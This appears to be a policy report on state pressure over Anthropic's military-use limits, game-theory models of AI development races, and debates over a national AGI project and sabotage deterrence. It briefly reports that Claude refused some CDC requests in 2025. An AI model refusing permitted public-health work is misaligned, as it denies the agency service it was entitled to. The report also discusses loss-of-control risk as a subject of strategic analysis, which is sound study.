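The government's best argument is that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Amodei himself wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

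A developer's limits can also cause practical problems in an emergency. A warship might come under attack by more drones than its crew can track. If Navy lawyers have approved software that picks targets by itself but the supplier's contract forbids that use, the captain can't renegotiate during the attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic's rules had already caused trouble in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army may not have time for that.

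Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Amodei wrote that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to improve them. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future, and thought they might be vital to national defence. A developer knows its models' weaknesses better than a buyer, and refusing to sell a product for a use it can't safely perform is ordinary engineering practice.

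The company argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An agency could ask an AI model to combine them into a profile of each person who attended a protest, and parts of that work might well be lawful because Congress never expected a machine to do it so easily. A promise to stick to lawful uses may therefore not prevent it.

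The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. It is a much weaker reason for telling other companies to stop all dealings with Anthropic, because such a boycott does nothing to return soldiers' decisions to elected control. Congress is also elected and could settle the matter by passing laws on autonomous weapons and bulk data. But Anthropic's solution also has a serious flaw, because a company's limits last only as long as its leaders want them to, as Google's seven-year pledge on weapons showed. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

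### How a state can move a developer's limits

A contract is the gentlest way for a government to get a developer to relax its limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military users during ordinary negotiations, before any official had threatened it. The January strategy replaced negotiation over these restrictions with a standard clause, so a company that wants Pentagon work now has to decide on its limits before it bids.

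Exclusion costs a company more than the lost contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It was unwilling to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The threat can also influence companies that officials never mention. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. A cautious supplier may now drop a limit or never adopt one, without any outsider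 learning of it.

Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Defense Production Act to try to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. He did not carry out this threat, so no court has ruled on whether the law allows it.

Developers also need things that only a government can grant. A data centre needs building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and foreign sales may need an export licence. Officials could approve these faster for companies that cooperate, or more slowly for others. The June 2026 export directive showed how quickly a government can cut off access to a model. In the January strategy, Hegseth offered computing power as an incentive, promising substantial investment, partnerships with companies that own data centres, and use of the Genesis Mission's platform. The Pentagon relied on contracts and exclusion in its dispute with Anthropic, so the idea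 that it would use permits in the same way is still a guess.

All of these methods work better when other suppliers are willing. If four companies sell models of similar quality and one refuses to allow a certain use, the military buys from the other three, the use goes ahead, and the company that refused loses revenue and influence. If that company's model is much better than the rest, the military has to choose between the model and the use, and the company's limit may hold. Hegseth was in the first situation when he told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. He was closer to the second when he praised Claude and threatened to compel its supply. His demands for parts that officials can swap and new models within 30 days make the first situation more common.

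Government pressure did not make Anthropic abandon its two limits, but it could still change what the military does with AI, because a limit that only one company keeps mostly affects which company gets the contract.

### What employees can do about it

Skilled employees can weaken the advantage of companies willing to do work that others refuse, because employees can object at several companies at once. Google's retreat from Project Maven is the usual example of staff pressure succeeding, but such pressure can also fail. In 2018 some Microsoft employees asked the company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft went ahead and won the contract the following year.

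Two surveys from that period measured how common such objections were. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their views depended heavily on the type of work. Of those asked about each use, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. Fifty-nine per cent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9 per cent opposed it.

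In spring 2020, Aiken and colleagues surveyed a different group, professionals at American AI companies, and found less hostility. About 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one imaginary contract. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle.

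These results conflict less than they seem to, since one headline figure is about autonomous weapons and the other is about Pentagon work in general. Both surveys suggest that staff object to particular uses, and Anthropic's limits also apply to particular uses. But only 17 per cent of the researchers and 4 per cent of the professionals responded, and each version of the imaginary contract had 19 to 27 readers. People also find it easier to say they would resign than to do it. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT came out, when the industry was smaller and had less at stake in Washington.

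Employees may not speak for the public. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had relatively little trust in the military to shape AI in the public interest, while Americans overall rated it among the most trustworthy institutions. An official could fairly argue that giving engineers a veto would be no more democratic than giving executives one.

In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, and they filed again in April. This was unusual because they were defending a competitor's right to refuse work that their own employers might take instead. It also put much less pressure on those employers than the Maven protest had in 2018, when Google's staff wrote to the one person who could end the contract. The judges could at most lift the penalty on Anthropic and had no power to make OpenAI or Google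 adopt the same limits.

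## Do government motives make a race for AI more dangerous?

Companies were already racing to build frontier AI before governments took a strong interest. Government motives make that race more dangerous if they increase what competitors gain by rushing, and less dangerous if they make competitors worry more about accidents. Researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In their models, a government that fears military defeat has a stronger reason to cut corners than one that wants industrial growth. But a government may also care about more of the harm from an accident than a company does, which makes caution easier to sustain.

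### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill, between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

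A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' skills range from 0 to μ, and skill matters more when μ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which often decides the race if μ is 1 but rarely does if μ is 10.

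Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, d:

- Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the benefit is d × s × e/μ.
- It would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by d. The cost is d/n.

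The benefit and the cost balance when s = μ/(e × n). If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If teams know their own skill but not their rivals', the weak ones take the most risk, since they are unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals the skill gap between the best two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race between enemies is very dangerous. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster that the formulas give for four examples.

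| | Nobody's skill is known | Teams know their own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

The danger is lower when skill matters more and when enmity is lower. It usually rises with the number of teams, but it can fall when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of skill) of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

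Surprisingly, information can raise the risk. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or only spoil a victory they would have had anyway. Once a team learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a clearer reason to cut corners. In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low, as the third example shows.

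A government takeover would lower n by merging several companies into one national project, but it would probably raise e, because rival states may dislike each other's success more than rival companies do. In the case without information, only the product of n and e matters, so a race with fewer competitors isn't necessarily safer. For example, if μ is 1, six companies with an enmity of 0.3 and two governments with an enmity of 0.9 both face a 44 per cent chance of disaster, because the product is 1.8 in each case. If everyone's skill is public, the chance is higher for the two governments, at 63 per cent, than for the six companies, at 56 per cent.

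### A game between two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI cautiously or fast. One of them is certain to get it first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is cautious, its chance of being first is x, which is less than a half. If either country goes fast, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

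These rules give a country the following average payoffs:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country is fast | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival is fast. The country pays c whatever it does, so it may as well go fast too and improve its chance of being first from x to a half. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in its chances multiplied by the difference between the two prizes. If the rival is cautious, going fast improves the country's chances by the same amount, from a half to 1 − x, but it now brings on a cost that neither country would otherwise have paid. The country therefore goes fast only if

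(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both go fast whatever they expect of each other, and they end up with the same even chance as under mutual caution, but each is worse off by c. If c is larger than the gain from haste, the countries are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable. Each country would prefer caution only if it trusts the other to be cautious too.

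### How the motives change the game

Abraham and colleagues gave both countries the same payoffs and did not distinguish between motives. The examples below extend their game to particular motives, and later to companies, using numbers that are only illustrative. Here x is 0.3, so haste raises a country's chance of being first by 0.2, and c is 10.

| Motive | A | B | Gain from haste | Result when c = 10 |
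|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 100 | 70 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Caution can hold |
| Military | 100 | 10 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 | Both race |
| Industrial, with prestige for the winner | 125 | 70 | 0.2 × 55 = 11 | Both race |

In the industrial case, the second country still does well because its factories and hospitals can use the technology a little later. If both countries are cautious, each gets 85 on average. A country that abandoned caution alone would get 81, so it has no reason to. In the military case, the first prize is no bigger than before, but coming second is much worse. Abandoning caution alone now raises a country's payoff from 55 to 63. Both countries therefore race, more from fear of losing than from hope of winning, and each ends up with 45.

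The prestige bonus of 25 turns the industrial case into a race because only the winner gets it. A bonus that both countries received would cancel out. South Korea's aim of being among the top three AI powers is closer to a shared bonus, since a country can achieve it without beating the leader. If foreign audiences admired restraint, as they came to do with nuclear weapons, prestige would reduce the gain from haste.

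### Why a state might be more careful than a company

Now suppose two companies compete for the industrial prizes, 100 and 70. An accident would still do harm of 10 to the country, but each company counts only 4 of this, because its owners can't lose more than they invested and much of the damage would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. The gain of 6 from haste exceeds 4, so both companies race, whereas a state that counts all 10 need not race. In general, a competitor that counts a fraction k of the harm c races even if its rival is careful when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than k × c.

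A state with a military motive races even though it counts the full harm of 10 at home, because its gain is 18. Whether governments make the race safer therefore depends on which grows more when they take over, the fear of coming second or the share of the harm that the decision-maker counts. Even a state that counts all the harm at home ignores the equal harm in the other country. An authority that cared equally about both countries would count a harm of 20 and no gain, because haste only moves the larger prize from one country to the other.

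Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains in more detail why companies give too little weight to the danger they add. In Gan's model, several AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all of them. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, close to the 4 in 10 above. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by finishing first.

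Gan calculated the results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| They race but count all the danger they add | (not stated) | 33 per cent |
| They count a third of it, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12 per cent |
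| One rule for all, chosen for their joint benefit | 69 months | 6 per cent |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47 per cent |

The first row comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is an assumption and not an estimate. The comparison between the rows is more informative. A government that controlled all the AI companies in a country could in principle impose the single rule in the last two rows. It would have more reason to do so than the companies, because Gan's rule counts only the companies' losses and not the public's. But Gan leaves out foreign competitors, and a government that feared one might allow only a short delay, which in this model prevents much less of the danger.

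Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the 2013 model to two states that may differ in how costly they consider a disaster. They expected democracies to consider it more costly, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a race is at least as safe, and usually safer, when states on average consider a disaster more costly. But a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival cutting corners.

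### Races that last for years

Countries can change their speed over time, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability q. When it does, the game ends with the payoffs described above. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

If each country must keep the same speed throughout, mutual caution is stable when the extra interim return from caution exceeds q/(1 − q) × (gain from haste − c). In the military example, the gain minus the cost (c) is 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round (q = 0.1), a country has to earn about 0.9 more per round from caution than from being the only fast country. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 8 more. A cautious country might earn this much more if customers avoided unreliable AI, but a fast one could also earn more by selling better products sooner.

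Caution is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both are cautious until one goes fast, after which both go fast permanently. The country that goes fast first has an advantage for only one round, but then suffers the harm of a race that lasts until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same at either speed, caution holds as long as c is greater than q times the gain from haste. In the military example, 10 is greater than 18q whenever q is below about 56 per cent. The two enemies who had to race in the single-round game can therefore avoid racing.

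A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. Secrecy lengthens that time, which makes AGI more likely to arrive before the other side reacts. Secrecy is therefore one way military involvement could make a race worse without changing the prizes. Sudden progress, as in an intelligence explosion, would also make AGI more likely to arrive before the other side reacts.

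### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, so a lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In most cases they examined, more decisive races were more dangerous, because a state has more reason to give up safety for a small lead when that lead is likely to bring victory.

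Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. When two states learn how strong they both are, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger of cutting corners outweighs the benefit of relaxing in highly decisive races between enemies, where luck matters little, but in less decisive races the benefit is greater and openness is safer. A secret government programme may therefore be more dangerous than an open one early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, while openness could make both states rush in a close finish.

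Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required. Spending rose until the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US economic output in 1944. The physicists tested the bomb in 1945 even though some of them still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Edward Teller had feared early on. Their calculations had shown this to be very unlikely.

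Exaggeration helped drive the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed its country was far behind. The United States sped up its own programme. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

These cases fit the model, but they don't test it very well. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so greater enmity could explain the rush for the bomb just as well as greater certainty. The missile case does show that a government may race in response to a rival's boasts, and governments have reasons to boast about AI too. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a more cooperative use of information, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue a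 dangerous technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which both the winner's and the loser's experiments are dangerous. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the overall risk, so it takes fewer precautions. This is another reason to expect trouble if several governments run their own large AI programmes, even if only one can be first.

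### Safety research can speed up a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that safety research can fail to make a race safer, because states may respond to a safer technology by using it sooner or in a more powerful form. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because better brakes make them feel protected.

In the industrial case of RAND's game, haste brings a gain of 6 and a loss of 10, and two countries could both stay cautious and lose nothing. If safety research halves the loss from haste to 5, the gain exceeds the loss, so both countries race and each loses 5. In the military case they were already racing, so the same research reduces each country's loss by 5. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire among moderate rivals who would otherwise have held back, and most clearly useful between bitter enemies who would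 race anyway.

The effect is milder in Gan's model, where safer methods still reduce the danger, but by less than they would if the companies didn't speed up. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Gan applies this result to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which commits AI companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they work.

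Stafford and colleagues also found that a state in second place can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. The trailing state waits until it knows how to use the technology more safely if hostility is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance. But if it is fairly capable and strongly fears the leader's victory, it may deploy a version it doesn't fully understand. If it then caught up, it could compete with less risk. A government that tries to hold back a hostile rival, for example by restricting chip exports, could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how far behind the rival ends up.

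### When it pays a state to stop

Countries in RAND's model can slow down but can't stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of C, which can be greater than 1 because a catastrophe may be worse than victory is good.

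Four situations can arise:

- In "safe harmony", both states pause whatever the other does.
- In the "trust" situation, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in RAND's coordination game.
- In "preemption", both race.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the other state races in the hope of overtaking it.

The industrial and military prizes used above correspond to a W of 0.3 and 0.9. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure the stronger side would win, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that with the industrial prizes, a mutual pause is stable even if loss of control does no harm beyond destroying the prize. With the military prizes, it is stable only if loss of control is at least 1.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival is already racing, an industrial state would pause alone only if loss of control were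 about twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and a military state only if it were about eight times as bad. All of these thresholds fall when the outcome of the race is more uncertain.

People who think superintelligence could end civilisation would say that it passes even the highest threshold. But the beliefs of state leaders are what matter for the race. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements, the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and the Biden administration's rules on sharing safety tests. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

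The Trump administration has told the Pentagon to put speed first, but it has also delayed models from two companies, mainly because of the models' hacking ability. The delays suggest that officials will hold a model back to prevent an immediate security threat, but they are weaker evidence of how officials view a loss of control over AI that may be years away.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a more pessimistic model, in which defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment is a future one. States therefore care more about their relative strength than about absolute safety. Each cuts alignment work to the minimum, because any state that slowed down to do more would lose ground. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is mostly about how much weight leaders give to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, which game theory can't settle.

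### The assumptions that matter most

The results of RAND's game depend heavily on how much countries believe haste improves their chance of being first. If a cautious country's chance were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the military gain from haste would fall from 18 to 4.5, and even two enemies could stay cautious. Abraham and colleagues add that haste might backfire, for instance if small accidents turned the public against AI, and that the second country to get AGI may gain from the first one's efforts. Governments that rush because they overestimate what speed can achieve would therefore create danger for no benefit.

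The game also assumes that one fast country causes all the harm and a second adds none, so when both are going fast, neither ever gains by slowing down alone. If each fast country added 10 to the harm, a gain of 6 would not justify going fast, so the industrial countries would stay cautious even against a fast rival, while the military countries would still race.

In the game, both countries also agree about the risk. If instead, in the industrial case, one government puts the loss from going fast at 10 and the other puts it at 3, the second goes fast because its gain is 6. The first then goes fast too, because it will suffer the consequences of the other's haste anyway. One government that underestimates the danger is therefore enough to start a race, and Shulman and Armstrong expected such a government to be the most likely to take the lead.

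Most of the models also have only one kind of competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* has teams, Gan has companies, and RAND's researchers assume that countries guide what their companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two equal players, although it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the real race. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) includes both states and private laboratories and separates economic payoffs from security ones. But Young gives every player the same weights for the two, so the model can't show what happens when a state cares more about security than a company does.

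This is a serious gap, because in 2026 governments mostly influence companies instead of replacing them. In the 2013 model, merging six companies into two national projects offset the effect of greater hostility between states. If the six companies kept competing separately but came to see a rival's success as their governments do, enmity would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 with no fall in the number of teams. With no information about skill and a μ of 1, the modelled chance of disaster would rise from 44 per cent to 81 per cent.

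## Would a national AI project provoke rival states or lead to agreements with them?

Supporters of a national AI project expect it to give the United States a safe lead and the strength to set terms for everyone else. Critics expect it to provoke sabotage, or a Chinese project that would not otherwise exist. Much of the disagreement depends on whether China is already trying to build AGI first, and there is little public evidence that it is.

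### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to make existing weapons obsolete within years, and thinks an elected government should control it for the same reason it controls nuclear weapons. He argues that a start-up could not stop Chinese spies from copying a finished model, and would lose its entire lead if they did. He also argues that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a national project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to slow down and solve safety problems. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would do this competently, but he thinks companies would do worse.

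Aschenbrenner imagines AI developers and cloud companies forming a joint venture with the government, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to an outright takeover of the laboratories. In his plan, the project comes first and makes an international agreement possible. Democracies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement. The coalition would then offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

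In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress would allow multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. The recommendation mentions neither safety nor any offer to other countries, so it includes the race from Aschenbrenner's plan but not the parts meant to make that race less dangerous. Axios (2025) noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration wanted much AI regulation.

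### Has the forecast come true?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. He expected a government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The first prediction was roughly right, since Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in spring 2026. The June order and the Super Intelligence Force followed.

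The national project that Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared by December 2026. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. The laboratories are still competitors, and private investors are paying for most of the computing power. The Genesis Mission is promoted with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, but it builds scientific tools. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain.

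His deadline is two years away, so the forecast has not failed yet. It is also hard to disprove, because he would count any arrangement that made AI development "functionally" a national security project. So far the government has gained influence over who may use the strongest models but has not taken charge of building them.

### Why a rival might sabotage the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the Commission's plan because they doubt that China would wait for it to succeed. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a rival such as China would have reason to act whether it expected the Americans to lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, including China, or to keep control of it, which would leave China at their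 mercy.

China would also have the means to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres, their cooling systems or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
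5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying the data centres would offer some protection from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the project in the meantime.

Hendrycks and colleagues picture the Commission's project as a desert compound that satellites could easily spot, but the Commission asked for contracts and priority orders, which could leave the work spread across many company sites. That would make the project harder to destroy in one attack, but it would alarm China almost as much, because the declared purpose would still be to get AGI first.

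They propose using this vulnerability as a deterrent. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each country refrains from bidding for dominance because it expects others to sabotage the attempt. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. They believe the conditions for MAIM already exist but that governments need to maintain them. They want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify the centres. Governments would also accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to let inspectors in.

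Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more realistic than a voluntary moratorium. Most moratorium proposals would halt development when a model showed a dangerous ability such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Sabotage can delay AI development more easily than it can stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one data centre. As these improve, a developer needs less computing power to reach the same level, so attacks on the largest data centres achieve less.

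Better security could also make the standoff more violent. If a well-defended project used AI to find and repair its own weaknesses, spying and cyberattacks might stop working. A rival would then have to choose between accepting defeat and firing missiles at a nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a narrow range in which the arrangement could work, where security is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and interfere.

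Covert sabotage may also fail to deter because the target may not know that it was attacked, or by whom. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because a sabotaged run may look like bad luck and cause no diplomatic crisis. But a developer that blames bad luck will try again, and one that suspects an attack may blame the wrong country. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller similarly argues that a threat to retaliate is less convincing when the victim may not know who attacked.

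It is also doubtful that the standoff already exists. Technology companies are still spending heavily on data centres, which they probably would not do if they expected a foreign power to disable them. A supporter of MAIM could reply that nobody has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. In that case the theory is untested, and its first test could be very dangerous. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could be worth the risk if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed imminent, because it would buy time.

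### If superintelligence is decisive, a race for it may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two beliefs held by those who want a race and try to show that these beliefs are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

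If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
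- The rival might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and the American project would have no lead to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the project's results, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

If these same beliefs are true, loss of control is also more likely and more harmful. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be especially dangerous. Its abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast for its owner to gain a decisive lead before others caught up, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their safety methods. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

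They conclude that the countries are in what they call a trust dilemma, like the coordination game in RAND's model. Each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still be useful. But the result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

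Another of their examples shows how a sensible government could choose to build superintelligence. Suppose US officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, they will go ahead. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

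The argument is strongest against people who consistently believe both that AI could give a decisive advantage and that humans could lose control of it. A leader might believe in the advantage but dismiss the danger. The Pentagon's instruction to worry more about slowness than "imperfect alignment" may suggest this view. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a government that wants only a general technological lead can reject the belief in a decisive advantage and keep competing.

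### Which of the reasons for racing hold up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing into four premises: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that supporters of racing still underestimate its dangers. If development goes twice as fast, for example, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and laws, treaties and public debate can't speed up to match. Even a perfectly aligned AGI could fall into the wrong hands or lead a frightened rival to start a war.

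They then question the second premise, arguing that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, not merely first. A country with today's best model probably could not dominate one whose model was slightly worse, and the country behind could catch up by theft or slow the leader by sabotage. A self-accelerating burst of progress might create a larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

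They illustrate the argument with payoffs for two competitors, whose exact size matters less than their order:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

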